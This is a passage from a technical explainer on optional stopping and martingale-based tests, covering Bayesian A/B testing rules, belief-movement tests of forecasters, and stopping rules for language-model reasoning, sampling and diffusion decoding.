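When the app worked, the e-process was less likely to detect the effect than an ordinary test with the same number of pupils. By 200 pupils per group, it had detected the effect in 21 percent of studies, compared with 52 percent for a test planned for exactly that size. By 400, the figures were 48 and 81 percent. The e-process reached 92 percent by 1,000 pupils per group, and half of the studies that detected the effect had stopped by 390. An experimenter who knows how many pupils she needs and will look only once is therefore better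 off with the ordinary test. The e-process is useful when she doesn't know the effect size or cannot commit to looking only once.

A test with a planned number of looks at the data misses fewer real effects than one that allows unlimited looks. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* compares a Bayes factor with an O'Brien–Fleming design, the kind common in drug trials, for the same effect and maximum sample size. With 14 planned looks, the O'Brien–Fleming design detected 99.6 percent of real effects, and the Bayes factor detected 94.1 percent. Part of the gap arises because the O'Brien–Fleming design used its full 5 percent allowance for false positives, while the Bayes factor had a false-positive rate of only 1.1 percent. Among tests that found the effect, the Bayes factor stopped slightly earlier, after 405 observations per group compared with 430 for the O'Brien–Fleming design.

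### Which Bayesian rules limit which errors

"Bayesian A/B testing" can refer to several stopping rules with very different error rates. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* sorts them by their guarantees. The simulated error rates in the table come from tests with 100 looks.

| Stop when | Prior on the effect | Tests with no effect that produce a winner | Winners that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
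| The new version is better with probability above 0.95 | Flat | No limit; 30% in simulation | No limit |
| The expected loss from choosing wrongly is small | Flat | No limit; 50% in simulation | No limit |
| The Bayes factor reaches 20 | Any proper prior fixed in advance | At most 5%; under 2% in simulation | Depends on how many changes work |
| A weighted Bayes factor reaches 20 | Estimated from past tests | At most 5% for each metric | Limited for each metric if past tests are representative |

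Several commercial platforms use a flat or nearly flat prior by default. With a flat prior, the probability that the new version is better exceeds 0.95 exactly when a one-sided p-value is below 0.05. Stopping at that threshold is therefore the same as repeated significance testing, even though the dashboard shows a posterior probability.

A flat prior cannot give a Bayes factor either. Its total weight is infinite, so the result contains an arbitrary constant, as in Armitage's problem. Without a Bayes factor, there is no process that starts at 1 and no threshold to which Ville's inequality could apply.

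The rule based on expected loss instead stops the test when choosing the wrong version would do little harm, then selects whichever version is ahead. If the versions are equally good, it selects the new one half the time. This is reasonable if launching a useless change costs nothing. In simulations where 30 percent of changes had a real effect, a rule that required a Bayes factor of only 2 did better once a launch cost more than about 2 percent of a typical real effect.

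The weighted Bayes factor in the last row is $(1-p)+pB_t$, where $p$ is the estimated share of changes that work. In betting terms, the gambler keeps a share $1-p$ of her money in her pocket, so this is still a test martingale. The posterior probability of no effect is

$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+pB_t}.$$

If $p=0.3$, a weighted value of 20 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 64 and a posterior probability of no effect of 3.5 percent. A wrong estimate of $p$ would make the 3.5 percent figure wrong but would not affect the 5 percent limit on false positives.

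Both limits apply to a single metric, but companies often track ten or more and launch a change if any of them improves. In simulations with ten metrics and a correct prior, about 7 percent of the tests with no effect produced at least one winner, and about 13 percent of the changes launched had no effect. When the company estimated the prior only from successful tests, $p$ was close to 1, and 20 percent of the tests with no effect produced a winner.

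A rule that stops when the posterior probability that the new version is better exceeds 0.95 has a bounded Type I error rate if the prior comes from past tests. Such a prior puts positive probability on exactly zero effect, so when the rule stops, the posterior probability of no effect is below 0.05. With $p=0.3$, the bound on persistent experimenters from Savage's urns then limits the Type I error rate to 2.3 percent. The overview is too strict in giving no limit for this combination of rule and prior.

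### Shafer's caution

Ville's inequality concerns one test martingale, chosen in advance, and one planned series of observations. But a team may see a promising result and design a new experiment that nobody had thought of at the start. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, calls this optional continuation, to distinguish it from ending a planned experiment early. He says that people, himself included, have sometimes claimed that Ville's inequality authorizes optional continuation. He calls this "a careless formulation", because a theorem is only mathematics and "cannot authorize anything".

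Shafer instead starts from the principle that someone who begins with one unit of money, never risks more than that, and ends with a large amount has discredited the probabilities she bet against. Under this principle, she can choose each new experiment after seeing the last, provided she bets only the money she has left. If a team's first test ends with a Bayes factor of 4 and a newly designed test multiplies that by 6, the team has 24 units. If the first test ends at 0.5, the new one must multiply that by 40 to reach 20.

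A team that bets a new unit of money on each test has to report all of its bets together, dividing the total money at the end by the total at the start. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a feature, and one test ends with 20 units while the other 19 end with 0.5 each. The combined result is $29.5/20$, or about 1.5, which is almost no evidence that any version works.

Shafer also requires the gambler to report her final money, not the most she ever had. If the Bayes factor reaches 20 on Tuesday and falls to 3 by Friday, Ville's inequality still allows the team to quote a p-value of 0.05, based on Tuesday's peak. But its evidence against the null hypothesis on Friday is only 3, because it kept betting and lost most of its winnings.

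## Forecasters and language models: stopping on stated confidence

An A/B testing dashboard computes its odds from an explicit prior and likelihood. A forecaster or a language model may give only a number, such as "80 percent sure", and the person asking may stop once the number is high enough. This person can rely on the identity for a posterior at a stopping time only if the number is the probability of the hypothesis given the whole record.

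A stated confidence can fall short of this even if it is calibrated at every fixed time. The experimenter who remembers only the latest ball always gives a probability of 3/4 to the urn that matches its colour, and at any fixed draw she favours the correct urn three times in four. If a listener waits for her to say 3/4 for the mostly red urn and gives up after three draws, he will hear it in 63 of every 64 runs with the mostly red urn, but also in 37 of every 64 with the mostly black one. When he hears it and stops, the urn is therefore mostly red only 63 percent of the time. If he never gives up, he always hears it eventually, and the figure falls to 50 percent.

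Her numbers mislead him because they are not a martingale. To check whether a real forecaster's numbers are a martingale, a researcher needs a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw.

### How far beliefs should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive such a test from the martingale property. They measure uncertainty by $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$, which is largest at $\pi_t=1/2$ and zero at certainty, and movement by the sum of the squared changes in belief. For a single step, expanding the squares gives

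$$(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2-\big[\pi_t(1-\pi_t)-\pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big]=(2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1}).$$

The record at time $t$ fixes the factor $2\pi_t-1$, and the other factor averages zero because $\pi_t$ is a martingale. The right side therefore averages zero. Adding up $n$ steps,

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\Big]=E\big[\pi_0(1-\pi_0)-\pi_n(1-\pi_n)\big].$$

The expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A Bayesian who keeps changing her mind must, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

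Two draws from the urns, starting at even odds, confirm this.

| Two balls | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour | 5/8 | 0.085 | 0.160 |
| Different colours | 3/8 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.100 |

If the colours differ, the experimenter's probability moves to 3/4 or 1/4 and then back to where it started, so she has learned nothing despite the movement. If the colours match, her probability moves less in total, but she learns more. The two columns agree on average but not in either case.

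The identity still holds under optional stopping, because a posterior that freezes at a stopping time is still a martingale. Under Savage's rule, which ends at 27/28 in 14 runs out of 27, the remaining uncertainty averages 1/56, so the movement must average $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{56}$, or about 0.23. A researcher can therefore include forecasters who stopped updating when they felt sure, as long as they decided to stop using only information their forecasts already reflected.

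### Forecasters, baseball games and betting odds

If a forecaster starts at 1/2 and eventually learns the answer, her movement averages 1/4. Since movement is never negative, the chance that it reaches 5 is at most 5 percent, whatever evidence she sees. This limit is very loose. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of draws from urns like ours, the 5 percent cutoff is about 0.65.

Very small movement in a single forecast doesn't show that the forecaster updates too little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe. He runs a small risk of making one each day, and has an even chance of reaching election day without any. If he makes none, a rational observer's probability that he wins rises from 1/2 to 1 in many tiny steps, and the sum of their squares is close to zero. A researcher has to average over many forecasts to detect too little movement.

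Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 manuscript applies the averaged test to three large sets of data.

| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| The FanGraphs algorithm for baseball games | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair odds during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The 3,408 volunteers moved their forecasts 20 percent more than their gains in certainty justified. This tendency was a fairly stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the other. Random reporting errors could also produce excess movement, but to explain all of it, they would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points when a person's real belief was 50 percent, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

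FanGraphs estimates a team's chance of winning from past games that reached the same situation, so its estimate can ignore information from earlier in the current game. If teams leading 2–0 always won but teams leading 2–1 won only 75 percent of the time, an algorithm that used only the current score would drop from 100 to 75 percent when the trailing team scored, which no Bayesian could do. Augenblick and Rabin suggest this as one possible reason FanGraphs fails the test even though its predictions are calibrated. The betting odds came closest to passing. Excluding trades smaller than 1 percent of the average size lowers their ratio to 1.01.

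The factor $2\pi_t-1$ determines which errors the test can detect. Movement is excessive when beliefs tend to fall back towards 1/2, which happens if someone overreacts to news or neglects what she knew before. Confirmation bias and underreaction make beliefs tend to drift towards 0 or 1, so there is too little movement. The forgetful experimenter clearly fails the test, because each draw after the first adds 3/32 to her expected movement and leaves her uncertainty unchanged.

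The test misses other errors. The factor is zero at $\pi_t=1/2$, so a person who always moves from 1/2 to 3/4 passes. Anyone who ignores half the evidence but handles the rest correctly also passes. In simulations with 100 sequences of draws, the test detected a moderate overreaction 62 percent of the time, but it detected a wrong starting probability of 0.6 only 6 percent of the time, which is about its false alarm rate.

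Average excess movement can also be near zero, as expected of a Bayesian, because opposite errors cancel. As the title of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) indicates, people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. The paper separates the two errors by sorting excess movement by the time left until the outcome, a proxy for the strength of the news.

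A failed test does not prove that the forecaster broke Bayes' rule, because the researcher averages over what really happened, not over the forecaster's own probabilities. The experimenter who unknowingly draws from an evenly mixed urn makes every update correctly, but the total movement in her beliefs grows without limit. A wrong model is as dangerous as a wrong calculation for someone deciding whether to stop based on her stated confidence.

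### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply a related test to language models that reason in writing before they answer. Let $b$ be the model's belief before a step of reasoning and $\Delta b$ the change that follows. They fit the line

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\text{error}$$

across many questions and call the fitted slope $\beta_1$ the Martingale Score. If beliefs are a martingale, the earlier belief cannot predict the change and the true slope is zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

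The score and the movement test measure nearly the same thing with opposite signs. When the earlier beliefs average 1/2, excess movement equals $-2\beta_1$ times their variance, so an entrenched reasoner has a positive score and too little movement.

The questions came from forecasting sites, a web forum where people invite others to change their minds, and paper acceptance decisions at a machine learning conference. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some runs added an instruction to be critical of prior opinions, and others added an instruction to argue only for the existing belief. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability to every step.

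With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the forum questions. At 0.037, an estimate that starts at 0.9 gains about 3 percentage points more per step than one that starts at 0.1, a small difference that can add up over a long chain. Telling models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. In debates about forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

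He and colleagues also compared the size of the Martingale Score with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Set-ups with larger Martingale Scores tended to forecast worse. For step-by-step forecasting, the fitted Brier score is slightly better than that of a constant 50 percent guess when the Martingale Score is zero, and worse when it is 0.04. This makes the Martingale Score useful when the outcomes aren't yet known. But this correlation across set-ups doesn't show that reducing entrenchment would improve the forecasts, and He and colleagues exclude the paper decisions from the finding when they discuss its limitations.

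The judge is the weakest part of the design. It is told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how the judge responds to an argument. It also receives the whole chain at once and has to ignore the later steps when it scores the early ones. If it doesn't fully ignore them, its estimates of the early beliefs will be shifted towards the final one, and even a perfect martingale will have a positive slope. He and colleagues found that other models and two human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, but this agreement doesn't rule out a hindsight bias that all the judges share.

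Random errors by the judge have the opposite effect. A belief that the judge reads too high will usually seem to fall at the next step. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, a true martingale will have an average slope of about

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\sigma^2}$$

and an excess movement of $2\sigma^2$ per step. With true beliefs spread by 0.25 and reading errors of 0.1, the slope is −0.14. Random error could therefore have hidden some entrenchment in these results, but could not have created it.

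### Models that answer the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask a model to answer one multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in view. They read the probability of each option directly from the model's output, without using a judge. No new evidence arrives, so the average probability of each option over many such runs should stay constant from one answer to the next.

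When Llama 3.1 8B answered a common-sense question in this way, the averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the early drift disappeared when the prompt began with five answers the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues also trained models to drift less without losing accuracy.

A constant average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient, as Kim and colleagues note and as the sequence $-A, A, -A, A,\ldots$ showed. Someone who stops at the first high probability is most likely to stop during the early drift, when the probability is least stable. Even after it settles, the probability only indicates what the model will keep answering, because the model's own answers give it no new information about the question.

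### Agents that overreact to data

In the Martingale Score experiments, models reasoned mostly from information they already had. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models fresh data. In each of seven tasks, such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction, a model chose a batch of experiments, saw the results and chose again. A judge used the model's written reasoning to estimate the probability the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best design. Akke and colleagues also inferred the model's beliefs from the experiments it chose, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

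They applied both the movement test and the Martingale Score, correcting each for random reading errors that would otherwise make a perfectly rational agent seem to overreact. After the correction, the models still moved too much and had negative scores at every step, whether the prompt named the chemicals, described them under generic labels or removed the chemistry altogether. The largest swing came after the first batch of results.

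This finding is the opposite of entrenchment, and the difference in evidence may explain why. Models tend to confirm their first opinion when they argue with themselves, but tend to abandon it when they receive a few noisy measurements. The beliefs in Akke and colleagues' study cover one ingredient at a time, so they leave out opinions about combinations, such as a temperature that works only with one catalyst.

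Overreaction is the more obvious danger for anyone who stops on confidence. Suppose an experimenter counts every ball twice, so that each red ball multiplies her odds by 9 instead of 3. When red leads by two, she reports 81/82, or almost 99 percent, but the correct posterior is 9/10, or 90 percent. Anyone who waits for her to reach 95 percent will stop at that point and be wrong one time in ten. Over two draws, her movement is about 50 percent larger than her fall in uncertainty, so the movement test would detect her overreaction.

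### Sampling until one answer is likely enough

Stopping early saves computing time when sampling answers from a language model. In a common method called self-consistency, a user asks a model the same question a fixed number of times, say 16, and takes the most frequent answer. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Confidence-Guided Early Stopping, which samples answers one at a time and stops when the posterior probability of one of them passes a threshold $q$.

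Suppose there are $K$ candidate answers $a_1,\ldots,a_K$. The $t$-th sample gives an answer $R_t$ and a confidence $C_t$ between 0 and 1, which usually comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. If $a_i$ is correct, the method takes the probability of the sampled answer to be

$$P(R_t\mid C_t,\,a_i\text{ correct})=\begin{cases}C_t & \text{if }R_t=a_i,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-C_t}{K-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

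The score of $a_i$ is the product of these factors over all samples, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates. If there are two candidates and every stated confidence is 3/4, each answer multiplies the odds by 3, just as a ball from the urns does.

Suppose there are three candidates, 12, 15 and 20, and the model answers 12 with confidence 0.8, then 15 with confidence 0.6, then 12 with confidence 0.9. The products are

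$$12:\;0.8\times0.2\times0.9=0.144,\qquad 15:\;0.1\times0.6\times0.05=0.003,\qquad 20:\;0.1\times0.2\times0.05=0.001 .$$

The score of 12 is therefore 0.144/0.148, or 0.973. It was 0.8 after one sample and 0.667 after two, so a user with a threshold of 0.95 stops at the third.

These scores are true posteriors under four assumptions. The samples for a given question are independent and have the same distribution. Every candidate is equally likely to be correct before sampling. A sample with confidence $C_t$ is correct with probability $C_t$, and if it is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the incorrect candidates. The distribution of confidences does not depend on which candidate is correct.

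The guarantee then follows from the identity at a stopping time. Let $X_i^{(m)}$ be the score of $a_i$ after $m$ samples, and let $T$ be the number of samples when the user stops, either at the threshold or because her budget has run out. Her decision depends only on the samples so far, so, as Aghazadeh and colleagues show, the final score is still a true posterior:

$$P(a_i\text{ correct}\mid\mathcal F_T)=X_i^{(T)} .$$

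If she stopped at the threshold, the leading score is at least $q$, so the chance that the leading answer is wrong is at most $1-q$. If the budget ran out first, the chance of error is still one minus the leading score, but this chance may be large.

#### Savings and accuracy

Aghazadeh and colleagues tested the method with two small open models on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Among the versions that used the model's own confidence signal, the one that needed the fewest samples averaged 6.7 per question instead of 16, a reduction of 58 percent, and lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the reduction came from easy questions. School arithmetic needed 2.4 samples per question, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, needed 12.4 and lost 2.1 points.

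These figures make the method look slightly better than it would in practice. For each set of questions, Aghazadeh and colleagues reported the lowest threshold that came within 0.2 points of self-consistency, or the highest they tried if none did. A user without the correct answers would have to choose the threshold in advance. She would also have to request answers in sequence, whereas with self-consistency she could request all 16 at once.

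#### When the confidence is wrong

The guarantee needs more than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.8. On 80 percent of questions it gives the right answer every time, and on the rest it gives the same wrong answer every time. The model is perfectly calibrated across questions. But with two candidates, three identical answers raise the score to 64/65, or 0.985, while the true probability is still 0.8 because the second and third answers add no evidence. The method assumes that a model's mistakes on a question are independent, and a model with a fixed misconception violates this assumption even if its confidence is well calibrated.

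Without the assumptions about confidence, the bound of $1-q$ disappears. In its place Aghazadeh and colleagues prove a weaker theorem about endless sampling. Each sample of the correct answer raises its log odds against a given rival by

$$\ell(C_t)=\log\frac{C_t(K-1)}{1-C_t},$$

and each sample of the rival lowers them by the same formula. If the average change is positive against every rival, the score of the correct answer tends to 1. If it is negative against any of them, the score tends to 0.

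The condition can hold even when the correct answer is in the minority. Suppose there are three candidates, and the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time with confidence 0.9 and each wrong answer 35 percent of the time with confidence 0.6. The average change is $0.3\log18-0.35\log3\approx0.48$, so the right answer eventually wins, although a majority vote would reject it. But the theorem does not limit errors when the score first passes 0.95, which is when the user stops. For the model with a fixed misconception, the average change is negative on the questions it gets wrong, so more samples make the score more misleading.

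The results on GPQA show that an average measure of calibration can miss the problem. A separate model that graded the answers had a calibration error of 0.05 both on GPQA and on a set of competition mathematics problems. But it graded a correct answer above a wrong one 69 percent of the time on GPQA, compared with 95 percent on the mathematics, and it reduced the number of samples by 13 percent, compared with 71 percent. A grader that gives every answer the average success rate is calibrated but does not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

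### Stopping on agreement instead

One way to avoid stated confidence is to ignore it and count answers. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, stop when the posterior probability that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often reaches $1-\delta$. Their prior describes how concentrated the model's answers usually are, which they learn from earlier questions. If there are two possible answers and the model gives its favourite with probability $p$, the rule is to stop when one answer leads by at least

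$$\frac{\log\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)}{\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)} .$$

With $p=3/4$ and $\delta=1/28$ this is a lead of three, the same as in Wald's test with the urns.

The guarantee holds regardless of the model's confidence, but it covers only which answer the model tends to give. If a model has a fixed misconception, its answers will agree quickly, and the user will correctly identify its most common answer even though that answer is wrong. The prior can also be wrong if the new questions are harder than the old ones.

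With many possible answers, the exact posterior takes too long to compute, so Huang and colleagues keep only the counts of the two most frequent answers and the total for the rest. They prove that this requires almost no extra samples when $\delta$ is very small. But the shortcut discards part of the record, so the posterior given the current counts may differ from the posterior given the whole history of counts. The identity at a stopping time is therefore not guaranteed to hold, for the same reason it failed for the forgetful experimenter.

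### Fixing words early in diffusion models

Most language models write one word after another. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, using the words already in place to predict the others. Many predictions stop changing long before the last step. In *Just on Time*, Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026) save time by making a word final as soon as the model's first choice is at least $r$ times as probable as its second.

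The risk is that later context would have favoured the second choice. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct and the right word is one of the two. When the model fixes the first choice, the second has a probability of at most $1/(1+r)$. To overtake, it would have to reach 1/2 as the other blanks fill in. Its probability is a martingale, so the reversal bound from Savage's urns gives

$$P(\text{the second choice ever overtakes})\le\frac{1/(1+r)}{1/2}=\frac2{1+r} .$$

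For $r=90$ this is 2.2 percent per word, so the expected number of changes in a text of 256 words or word fragments is at most 5.6.

On school arithmetic problems, the method made one model 5.5 times as fast and lowered its score from 81.1 to 78.8 percent. On a programming test, it was 19.6 times as fast, and the score fell from 59.1 to 58.5 percent. The bound does not cover errors that can arise when the model finalizes several words in one step, since words that are each likely may not fit together.

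Kohut and colleagues also state what happens when the model's probabilities are wrong. For any number $k>0$, the chance of an overtaking is at most

$$\frac2{1+k}+P\Big(\text{stated ratio}\ge r\text{ and true probability of the second choice}>\frac1{1+k}\Big).$$

The second term is the chance that the model's confidence is high enough to fix a word when it should not be. Setting $k=r$ and raising $r$ from 90 to 150 lowers the first term, the risk from stopping early, from 2.2 to 1.3 percent, but does not guarantee that the second will fall. In the experiments, thresholds of 120 to 150 did not fully restore the original quality, and Kohut and colleagues suggest miscalibration as a possible reason.
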